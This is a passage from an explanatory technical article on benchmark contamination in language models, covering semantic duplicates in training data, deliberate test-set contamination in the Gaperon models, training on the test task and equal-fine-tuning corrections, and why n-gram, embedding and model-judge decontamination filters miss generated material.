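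The results were different on ZebraLogic. Training on exact copies raised scores on the unseen half by 6.5 points and on the seen half by a further 5, but semantic duplicates brought little or nothing. Training on the version that reordered, renamed and reworded everything lowered the score by almost 9 points. A person who had mastered a puzzle about colours would have no trouble with the same puzzle about shapes, so the training items were duplicates in the functional sense. The model didn't benefit from them, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the answers than to the method from the exact copies.

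Because of the leak into Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles, so the baseline may have included some of the possible gain. The Olmo 3 model card lists scores of 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the preference data and attribute only the last rise to contamination. The control is weak here too, because ARC's science questions have little to do with logic grids.

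On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied items. Semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points from a baseline of about 46, but that half was easier. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored about 6 points higher on it than on the other half, so its starting score there was roughly 49. Measured from 49, the gain is only about 4 points, which could easily be noise on a benchmark this small.

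More surprisingly, HumanEval, the control, rose from 55.3 to 67.0. It gained more than the benchmark itself, whereas shallow generalization would have produced the opposite result. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the duplicates were good training data, rich and varied enough to require some generalization. That is plausible, because a strong model had written several commented solutions to each task. HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so part of the rise could come from practice in the same kind of task.

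So of the three benchmarks, MuSR shows shallow generalization clearly, ZebraLogic shows it only for exact copies, and MBPP contradicts it.

The experiments used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A critic could object that so little capacity forces the model to learn templates instead of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that the limit applies equally to every kind of training data, so comparisons between kinds still hold. This supports the comparison between duplicates and non-duplicates, but not the conclusion that the gains are shallow, because a limit that made all learning shallow would produce flat controls in every run. The researchers also cite evidence that LoRA with enough capacity performs much like full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

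### Similar items that are not duplicates

The runs in the table with similar non-duplicates are the most relevant to topic-guided data. This data always covers a benchmark's subjects, but only some of it shares a solution with a test item. If topical similarity alone raised scores, nearly all topic-guided data would be a problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues found no sign that fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicates raises scores. MuSR scores changed by −0.7 to +2.6 points and MBPP scores by +2.4, all small enough to be noise. ZebraLogic scores fell by 14 points. The texts closest to ZebraLogic's puzzles were mostly logic riddles from the web, which share the puzzles' subject and general idea but are usually simpler. Training on easy riddles may have taught the model to stop reasoning too early, though nobody has tested that explanation.

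This is the best available evidence that training data on the same subject as a benchmark does not in itself inflate a score, but some limits of this evidence matter a good deal for generated data.

The texts in the corpus closest to MuSR problems had a cosine similarity of only 0.40 and were nothing like them, so the run provides little evidence about what a generator would produce if a developer asked it for murder mysteries with two suspects.

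The similar texts also appear to have come from Olmo 3's own post-training datasets, since the runs are named after the three post-training stages. If so, the model had already trained on them, and a second round would probably add little. Newly generated text on the same subjects might have a larger effect.

MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP mostly test procedures, so the subject of an item is nearly irrelevant; knowing more about fruit, for example, doesn't help solve the Mara item. On MMLU or GPQA, however, a text on the right subject may contain the fact needed to answer a question. The null result therefore applies more safely to generated puzzles and programs than to generated textbooks.

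Topic guidance also makes duplicates more likely. The experiment suggests that the rest of the output is mostly harmless, but it gives no reason to think the same of the whole dataset.

### A realistic dose

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates exaggerates their influence, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary data at a rate estimated from their search. For each MBPP problem, they took the 0.1% of training texts that were most similar to it and judged a random 100 of these. On average, 40 were duplicates. If the remaining 99.9% of texts contain none, the rate is

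0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004

or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training texts for each test item.

They applied this rate of 4 in 10,000 per test item to MuSR, using a fine-tuning set of 10,000 items. Four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries, half of the benchmark, made 500 items, or 5% of the set. A clean run used the same data without the 500 replacements.

The first runs gave a mixed picture. On the unseen half, the contaminated Olmo 3 model scored about 4 points higher than the clean one, while the contaminated Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored slightly lower than its clean counterpart. A replication on three models, with 20 evaluations per question, was more consistent. These are its scores on the unseen half, after five and ten epochs (passes through the training data):

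| Model | Before | Clean, 5 epochs | Contaminated, 5 epochs | Clean, 10 epochs | Contaminated, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 |

After ten epochs, the contaminated models scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than the clean ones on mysteries that had no duplicate in training, and 13 to 17 points higher on the half that did. The extra 3 to 6 points came from having a duplicate of the particular item. As in the controlled runs, most of the gain applied across the benchmark, whether or not an item had a duplicate.

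A summary titled *soft contamination* on co-author Gavin Leech's website gives a larger range of 13 to 19 points for held-out items. Those figures match the replication when measured from the score before fine-tuning. But clean fine-tuning also raised the scores by 1 to 8 points, so the lead over the clean run is the better estimate of the duplicates' effect.

Training on exact copies at the same dose had different effects from training on semantic duplicates. After ten epochs on exact copies, the two Qwen models had memorised the seen items, answering 99% to 100% of them correctly, but they still did about as well on the unseen half as the models trained on semantic duplicates. Olmo 3 reached 75.5% on the seen half and only 51.2% on the unseen half, so it memorised many answers and learned little else. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* similarly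 reports that much smaller models, of up to 344 million parameters, improved their scores through memorisation rather than generalisation after seeing copies of the MATH test set during pretraining. Variation between training items may lead a model to learn the method, although the larger Qwen models learned it from copies.

Each MuSR mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. Olmo 3 started at 49.8% on the unseen half and finished the clean run at 51.0%, so without contamination it could barely do the task at all. Suppose a model solves a share k of the mysteries and guesses the rest. Its score is then

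k + (1 − k)/2

which means that k = 2 × score − 1. By this measure the contaminated Olmo 3 solved about 25% of the unseen mysteries and the clean one 2%. The ten-point gains in the table therefore stand for a difference of 20 to 23 points in the share of mysteries solved. They also come from models with a lot of room to improve, and a model that was already good at such stories might gain much less.

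Part of Olmo 3's gap comes from the clean model getting worse. After five epochs, the contaminated model scored 56.5% and the clean model 57.4%, so contamination had produced no gain. After ten, the contaminated score had risen to 62.4% and the clean score had fallen to 51.0%. A developer would normally keep the better version of the clean model, and the contaminated model leads that version by 5 points. With 125 mysteries in each half, the standard error of a single score is over 4 points. The lead at ten epochs is statistically significant in all three models, but only narrowly for Olmo 3 (p = 0.037).

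The number of epochs also affects how realistic the experiment is. With four duplicates and ten epochs, the model trains on versions of each seen mystery 40 times. Developers usually pretrain on most text only once, though they do repeat small, valued datasets, as the Soofi S team did with QA-base.

The weakest step in the argument is the rate. Spiesberger and colleagues measured it on MBPP, whose beginners' exercises occur all over the web, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. They had a good reason to choose MuSR, since a model that has not been trained on duplicates gives a clean baseline. But the result only shows what would happen to a MuSR score if murder mysteries of this type were as common in training data as exercises on sorting a list. For CodeForces, where the search found only a few duplicates per problem, a realistic rate would be much lower.

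The rate looks high even for MBPP. At 4 in 10,000, each problem would have about 140,000 duplicates among the 350 million texts searched. The 257 test problems would together account for 10% of the texts if each text duplicated at most one problem. Some texts certainly duplicate several, because the exercises resemble one another, but 10% is hard to believe for a corpus that is mostly web pages. The rate may be more accurate for fine-tuning data, which contains many more programming tasks.

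Generated data could reach 5% even if no similar material were picked up by chance from the web. A developer who wanted training data for multi-step reasoning could use MuSR's own code to generate 500 new mysteries in an afternoon. The experiment is a fair model of that case, and the developer's MuSR score would rise even though no test item had been copied.

### Gaperon's deliberate contamination

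*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a French team's family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The ordinary versions scored below most rivals on benchmarks, and the team wanted to know how far deliberately training on the test sets could close the gap. They collected the training and test sets of more than 40 benchmarks, shuffled the answer options where they could, and mixed this material into a last training stage of 100 billion tokens.

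Adding benchmark data helped less than the team had expected. It had to make up 16% of the training mix before the 8B model matched the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. Larger shares brought diminishing gains, even though the model then went through the benchmark data hundreds of times. The team stopped at 75%. Beyond that, the model only recited the items, and its scores collapsed when the wording of the evaluation prompt differed slightly from the training format.

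This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose models scored 100% on GSM8K and HumanEval after fine-tuning on the unaltered test sets. The main difference is that Yang and colleagues trained on one test set and nothing else, whereas Godey and colleagues believe the rest of their mix kept the model from fitting the benchmark items completely. The 16% share was also divided among more than 40 benchmarks, so each made up less than 0.4% of the mix on average. Spiesberger and colleagues gave 5% of their data to half of a single benchmark.

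Model size probably matters as well. The 8B and 24B models both scored about 52% on MMLU before contamination. After it, the 8B model reached 64.9% and the 24B model 79.8%. If larger models learn more from the same test items, experiments on 7B to 9B models could understate the effect on the largest ones.

Before adding the test sets, Godey and colleagues had trained the 8B model on the benchmarks' training splits, which made up about 0.7% of a 400-billion-token stage, or roughly 3 billion tokens. Training splits are samples from P_bench, so this should have produced the kind of benchmark-wide gain that appeared on MuSR. The average score rose only from 66.9% to 67.1%. The earlier mix had already contained Flan, so the model may have gained most of the available benefit before this stage began, but the small increase is still useful evidence to set against the MuSR result.

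Godey and colleagues then tested the contaminated 8B models on four benchmarks that were not in the mix:

| Share of benchmark data | PROST | StoryCloze | CareQA | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training splits only | 32.8 | 74.0 | 39.4 | 40.5 |
| 8% | 33.1 | 74.1 | 55.2 | 41.2 |
| 16% | 34.3 | 74.7 | 56.3 | 39.8 |
| 50% | 36.3 | 75.0 | 54.8 | 40.2 |

Scores on three of the benchmarks changed by less than 4 points, much like the flat controls in the Olmo 3 experiments. The score on CareQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose by about 16 points. CareQA most resembles MMLU, which also has multiple-choice questions on medicine. The model could have learned medicine from the MMLU items or become better at choosing among lettered options. Nearly all of the gain appeared with an 8% share of benchmark data, and six times as much added nothing further. That is easier to explain if the model was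 learning how to take this kind of test.

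## Practice in the test's task and format

Generated data can raise a score without duplicating any test item, by giving the model practice with the kind of question the benchmark uses. A model that has worked through a million four-option exam questions on other material has learned to compare the options and reply with a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. Benchmark-seeded collections like NVIDIA's are a concentrated source of such practice, but any pipeline that turns text into questions with answers supplies some.

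### The same knowledge in two formats

Suppose a test question is "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" and the options are oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and helium. In a cloze evaluation, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. In a lettered evaluation, the prompt also lists the options, marked A to D, and the model must pick a letter. A model trained only on web text may continue the question with "carbon dioxide" and still fail the lettered version, because it has had little practice connecting answers to letters. Small models in particular tend strongly to choose A.

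Let k be the share of questions whose answers a model knows, and m the share on which it can handle the lettered format. If the two are independent and the model otherwise guesses among four options, its expected score is

score = mk + (1 − mk)/4 = 1/4 + (3/4)mk

A model that knows 60% of the answers and can handle the format half the time scores 47.5%. If practice enables it to handle the format every time, its score rises to 70%, even though it has learned no new facts. A model that knows only 30% of the answers but always handles the format also scores 47.5%, so the score alone doesn't show which model knows more.

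Models pick up question formats at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became competent at retrieving facts in each format during training. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 steps, answer open questions after 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000 steps, and the model could verify statements only at the long-context stage.

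### Equal practice for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much of the apparent progress between models came from this kind of practice. They divided 56 base models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and the latest were from June 2024. Around November 2023, developers began to report including instruction data in pretraining (Qwen, Olmo 1.7), reworking pretraining text to resemble question answering (StableLM 2) and choosing data mixtures by benchmark results (Gemma, Llama 3). Moving the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference.

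To compare models at equal computing power, they fitted the equation

score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the chance score, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the average lead of the newer models.

They then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data. The data consisted of about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for multiple choice, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for arithmetic. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. BBH is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

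| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, lettered | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After the fine-tuning, only the gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH were still statistically significant. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

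Leaked test questions probably don't explain the original gaps. ARC and HellaSwag normally use cloze evaluation, and in that form newer and older models differed by at most 1.2 points. The gap of 11 to 12 points appeared only when the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options. When they switched MMLU to cloze form, its gap shrank to 0.8 points. Newer models apparently knew about as much as older ones for the same computing power but were better at lettered questions.

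The researchers also reproduced the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data for one pass, and the copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

These models are several generations old, so the sizes of the gaps and the comparisons between model families are now mainly of historical interest. Before the correction, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and every Pythia model scored near chance, but afterward the three families followed much the same line. On MMLU, the correction changed a model's rank by 4.8 places on average, and in one case by 16.

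### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models score at chance and larger ones suddenly start to improve, which researchers call emergence. On MMLU, the older models in the study began to score above chance at about 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After they practiced on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line relating the score to the logarithm of computing power explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after it.

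The formula above suggests why. If m is close to zero, the score stays near 25% even as the model's knowledge grows, and the gains appear only once the model learns the format. An earlier explanation attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a smoother measure that accounts for the model's probabilities and still found the jump on MMLU.

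### Correcting a comparison

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task, so they recommend giving every model the same practice:

1. Collect task data, meaning questions of the benchmark's kind and format but none of its test items.
2. Fine-tune each model separately on that data, for long enough that more practice would add little.
3. Choose settings such as the learning rate on separate validation questions.
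4. Test all the fine-tuned models on the benchmark and compare these scores.

Suppose model A knows 60% of the answers and can handle the format half the time, while model B knows 50% and can handle it 80% of the time. If fine-tuning brings both to 100% on format, their order changes:

| Model | Answers known | Score as released | Score after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 47.5% | 70.0% |
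| B | 50% | 55.0% | 62.5% |

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the correction to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, using each benchmark's own training set. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the rankings on two benchmarks agreed. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

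Fine-tuning does not seem to have created this agreement by making all the models alike. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted text written in 2025, which is newer than any of the models. The results already matched the models' later benchmark rankings well (τ = 0.78).

Agreement between rankings is still weaker evidence than it looks. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a ranking that mostly followed size would be consistent across almost any set of tests but would help little in choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. That probably removed some of the cases where the correction works worst.

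The correction also depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question teaches the model the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The choice of the first question changed the MATH500 score by less than a point.

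To check whether training on test questions without their answers causes contamination, Wang and Heckel trained models on one half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same. The labeled question is essential for unfamiliar tasks. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because the training gives the full reward when all of the model's answers agree.

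The German company Aleph Alpha describes a lighter correction that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only ten vectors placed in front of each question. Training takes about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. Ten vectors can hold few new facts, so a gain would mostly reflect what the model could already do.

The book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) investigates why benchmarking has worked despite its flaws. Hardt's earlier article of the same name, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that a benchmark's useful product is its ranking of models. In image recognition, accuracy figures changed from one dataset to the next, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. On this view, unequal practice on a test's task does serious damage because it disturbs this order. The public leaderboard LM-Harmony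 now ranks models after equal fine-tuning.

Equal practice could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. When all models get equal fine-tuning before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by their underlying quality.

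### Hidden knowledge or new skill

If equal fine-tuning closes a gap between two models, the weaker one may have had the ability all along or may have acquired it during fine-tuning. For MMLU, the first explanation is more convincing. Wang and Heckel point out that MMLU's practice set is largely reading comprehension, which can teach a model to choose among options but little of the law or chemistry that the test covers. The cloze results are consistent with this explanation.

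The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The practice set had about 200 million tokens of mathematics, and three passes over it could well teach a model to solve word problems. The 19-point gap disappeared after training, so this much practice can make up for the newer models' advantage. But that advantage wasn't necessarily superficial, because the newer models may have learned real arithmetic from similar data.

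Wang and Heckel's method separates the two explanations better, since a model learns very little mathematics from one solved problem. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after the correction. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while a version already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Most of the ability must have been in the original model, although rewarding majority answers can also make a model more reliable at methods it previously used only sometimes.

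One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after the correction. These models had trained on answers written by a much stronger model, so synthetic data can add skill that format practice does not explain.

Knowing a fact and being able to express it are not always clearly separate. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* looked at facts that a model had first become able to retrieve in another format. By the step at which the researchers expected these facts to carry over, the model could retrieve 72.3% of them in multiple choice but only 31.9% in sentence completion. A model can therefore know a fact in one format and not in another, and practice in a format may be part of learning the fact.

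Evidence on rewritten web text is less direct. The study of 56 models included StableLM 2, whose pretraining text was reworked, but it compared whole models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reworking. The rewriting experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, in which question-and-answer prompts did best, come closer to isolating it because they held the generator constant. But they do not separate practice in answering questions from better coverage of facts. A cleaner experiment would rewrite the same pages once as questions with answers and once as plain prose, train a model on each version, and test both models on the same questions with and without lettered options. If the first model scored higher only when the options were included, the gain would come from practice in the format.

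### What equal fine-tuning leaves uncorrected

Many recent benchmarks come without training data, and some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models. Fine-tuning also adds computing time. For a 600-million-parameter model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as much computing time as a plain test, and their own method took 6.6 times as much.

Equal practice does not remove the advantage a model gains by memorising answers from semantic duplicates. Suppose model B had also memorised the answers to a quarter of the test items from reworded copies. After equal practice it would score 25% + 0.75 × 62.5%, or about 72%, and overtake model A again. If the duplicates taught a model a general method, as they did on MuSR, fine-tuning the other models on similar problems could give them the same benefit and cancel its advantage.

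The corrected score also describes a model that nobody has released. Zhang and colleagues call it a measure of potential and recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score. Potential matters to a company choosing a base model to fine-tune on its own documents. Someone who will use the model as it comes needs to know how it performs without extra training, preferably on questions in the form they will ask, which is rarely multiple choice.

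## Why decontamination filters miss generated material

Developers would have less need to correct scores afterwards if they could delete near-copies of test items before training. Nearly all the filters they run for this search for wording shared with the test items, which generated text seldom has.

### Searching for shared words

Spiesberger and colleagues collected the decontamination procedures described in nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every procedure they could identify compares strings of text. Most look for shared runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens, and GPT-4's developers looked for shared stretches of 50 characters. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic filter without explaining how it works.

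Very light rewording can defeat a search for shared runs of words. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". In a version that Yang and colleagues generated with a language model, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". These sentences share no run of three words. The whole problem has 52 words, but the longest runs it shares with the reworded version have four, such as "muffins for her friends", so a search for ten-word runs finds no match.

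A paraphraser can break every shared run of n words in an item of L words by changing only every n-th word, which takes L/n changes, rounded down. The duck problem needs five changes at n = 10 and four at n = 13. A generator that rewords a whole question changes far more words than this, and one that writes a new item from a topic or another example has no shared wording to break.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data, and counted how many each filter would remove:

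| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50 shared characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13 shared words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13 shared words | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detector | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

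No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. For CodeForces, the methods combined caught 125 of 1,150 pairs. MinHash, which estimates the share of short word sequences that two documents have in common, caught only one pair. The filters do better on CodeForces than on MBPP because more of the CodeForces duplicates are nearly word for word, but they miss some of those too.

The Olmo team had already filtered part of this data, so the percentages exclude the copies it deleted and understate how much a filter removes from raw text. They measure the duplicates that remain in the training data after ordinary filtering.

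### A reassuring audit of rephrased web text

To audit their rewritten web pages for contamination, Niklaus and colleagues took 5 billion tokens from each dataset and flagged every document that shared a run of ten words with an item from their twelve benchmarks. The rewritten text averaged 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 for the original web pages. In the worst combination of prompt and generator, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057%. They call this contamination negligible.

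A generator can recite test questions from memory, but the audit suggests that these generators did not do so often. If they had, the rewritten text would have had more matches than its source, and on average it had fewer. The search can also expose a bad dataset. REWIRE, an earlier collection of rewritten pages, had about 1,900 flagged documents per billion tokens, and three quarters of the matches were on HellaSwag and PIQA.

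The result doesn't show that the rewritten text contains few duplicates of test items, because rewriting reduces shared wording whether or not it changes the content. Suppose a web page contains an MMLU question, and the generator turns the page into an FAQ that includes the question in new words. The filter then flags one fewer document, but the model still trains on a duplicate. Cases like this could account for the entire drop from 841 to 735 flagged documents.

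The filter comparison suggests that the audit is almost no help in estimating how common semantic duplicates are. If a search flags 0.057% of documents, raises no false alarms and catches a share r of all duplicates, then duplicates make up 0.057%/r of the documents. That is about 0.9% if r is the 6.09% that the 13-word search caught on CodeForces, and 57% if r is the 0.10% it caught on MBPP. Neither figure is an estimate for this dataset, since the catch rates come from other data and a slightly different filter, but the audit is compatible with both.

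The audit also counts documents, whereas a benchmark score depends on how many test items have a duplicate. A few thousand documents are a tiny part of a large dataset but could cover an entire benchmark of a few hundred questions.

### Why no similarity threshold works

Embedding similarity compares meaning more directly. The filter deletes any training text whose cosine similarity to a test item exceeds a threshold.

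Yang and colleagues tested this on three MMLU subjects and on HumanEval. For each test they used 100 pairs made of a question and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. They measured the results by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates, with recall R, the share of real duplicates that the method flags:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. In this test, random guessing scores 0.5 and flagging every pair scores 0.67.

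| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history | Sociology in Chinese | HumanEval in Python | HumanEval in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 shared words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-QA embeddings | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.020 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 1 | not tested | not tested |
| Model as judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

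The word search found none of the reworded items, and it also flagged unrelated questions as matches. Its F1 on unaltered history questions was only 0.816, which means that if it found all 100 copies, it also flagged about 45 of the 100 random pairs. In algebra, two unrelated questions can match because both offer answer options such as "True, True" and "False, False".

The embeddings do well in several columns, but the test is easy. Random pairs usually have little in common, so almost any threshold separates them from rewordings. Even so, the researchers needed different thresholds for the two benchmarks, 0.5 for MMLU and either 0.6 or 0.9 for HumanEval depending on the embedding model.

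No single threshold works across the subjects of MMLU. Questions in abstract algebra resemble one another closely, so a threshold of 0.4 flags many that have different answers and solutions. A threshold of 0.8 works for abstract algebra but misses reworded questions in sociology.

Spiesberger and colleagues had a model label duplicates among 128,408 pairs from real training data, then compared the labels with the pairs' cosine similarity. Below about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A filter set at 0.8 would therefore delete some harmless texts and miss every duplicate with a lower score. Setting it at 0.5 would catch more duplicates but also delete many more harmless texts.

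Topic-guided data makes this trade-off worse because all of it is on the benchmark's subjects, so even harmless items are very similar to test questions. The sentence about growers packing apples might well score as more similar to the Mara item than the problem about parcels and carts does, although only the cart problem teaches the solution. When phi-1's developers used their loosest cut-off for similar programs, they discarded 40% of their exercises.

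### Retrieval followed by a judge

Yang and colleagues introduced a two-step method for this purpose, which they call the LLM decontaminator:

1. For each test item, use embeddings to find the k most similar training texts.
2. Ask a strong language model whether each of these texts is a reworded version of the test item.

Similarity now only selects candidates, so it doesn't have to separate duplicates from other texts on the same subject. In the test of 200 pairs, the judge was the only method that did well in every column.

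The choice of k, the number of closest texts checked for each test item, matters a good deal. Yang and colleagues used k = 1 for several of their audits of real datasets, which required one judgment per test item, or 164 for HumanEval. This setting misses any duplicate that is not the closest text. For most of the CodeForces problems with a duplicate in Olmo 3's data, the closest text was not a duplicate.

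A judge told to look only for rewordings will miss the plum problem, which has new names and numbers, and the cart problem, which is more general. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used was also told to count more general problems as duplicates, but it missed nearly a third of them on CodeForces. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that human annotators had marked as the same task, and it wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

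Retrieval makes the search feasible. Pairing 725 test problems with about 350 million texts gives some 254 billion pairs, but taking 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets leaves 362,500. Computing the embeddings took two days on eight H100 GPUs, or about 380 GPU-hours. Most of that text was a 1% sample of the pretraining data, so embedding all the pretraining data would take roughly 38,000 GPU-hours.

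Deleting every duplicate takes many more judgments than finding out whether a test item has one. To clean only the most similar 0.1% of texts for MBPP, a judge would have to read about 350,000 texts for each of 257 problems, a total of 90 million judgments for this sample alone. Even a perfect filter would delete a great many ordinary programming exercises, which developers have good reason to keep if they want a model that can program.

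Smaller models can do some of the judging. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the labels from their judge, one for each benchmark. On new pairs, of which a quarter were duplicates, the results were:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 97.7% | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| CodeForces | 97.3% | 83.6% | 0.90 |

These figures measure agreement with the judge, so the classifiers may have learned its mistakes. The precision also depends on the share of duplicates in the test. The MBPP classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 420 non-duplicates, or 0.7%. Suppose it ran on a million texts of which 400 duplicated a given problem, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP. It would find about 357 of them and raise about 7,100 false alarms, or 20 for each duplicate it found. Random texts are easier to reject than the similar ones in the test, so there would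 be fewer false alarms in practice. Still, a classifier that takes little compute works best after retrieval, when duplicates make up a large share of its input.

### Mehta's four-level detector

Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, combines several kinds of evidence in a method designed for synthetic data. It has four levels:

- Token level: the model under test assigns a probability to each token of a benchmark question. If even the least likely 20% of the tokens have high probabilities, the model may have seen the text.
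- Semantic level: the method flags a synthetic item if its embedding is close to a benchmark item, falls in the same cluster, and belongs to a group that is unusually dense for training data.
- Reasoning level: it compares the steps and structure of worked solutions.
- Performance level: it tests the model on the original questions and on five reworded versions of each, and looks for a drop in the score.

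Two of the method's levels test the behaviour of a model already trained on the data, so a developer cannot use the whole method to clean a dataset before training.

Mehta tested it on 450 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, with four kinds of contaminated data. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Topic-guided items | Similar reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 shared words | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.165 | 0.210 |
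| Embedding similarity | 0.520 | 0.695 | 0.490 | not given |
| Yang and colleagues' judge | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.550 | not given |
| Mehta's method | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.650 |

The main result is for topic-guided items. Mehta's abstract reports it as 0.76, compared with 0.17 to 0.49 for earlier methods. That range excludes the judge's result of 0.55.

An F1 of 0.76 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of the test items were contaminated. If half were, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, higher than any of the earlier methods.

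The same detector would do far worse on a normal dataset. Suppose it has a precision and recall of 0.76 on 100 contaminated and 100 clean items, so it catches 76 of the contaminated items and wrongly flags 24 of the clean ones. At the same rates, in a dataset of a million items with 1% contaminated, it would catch 7,600 and wrongly flag 237,600. Precision would fall to 0.03 and F1 to 0.06.

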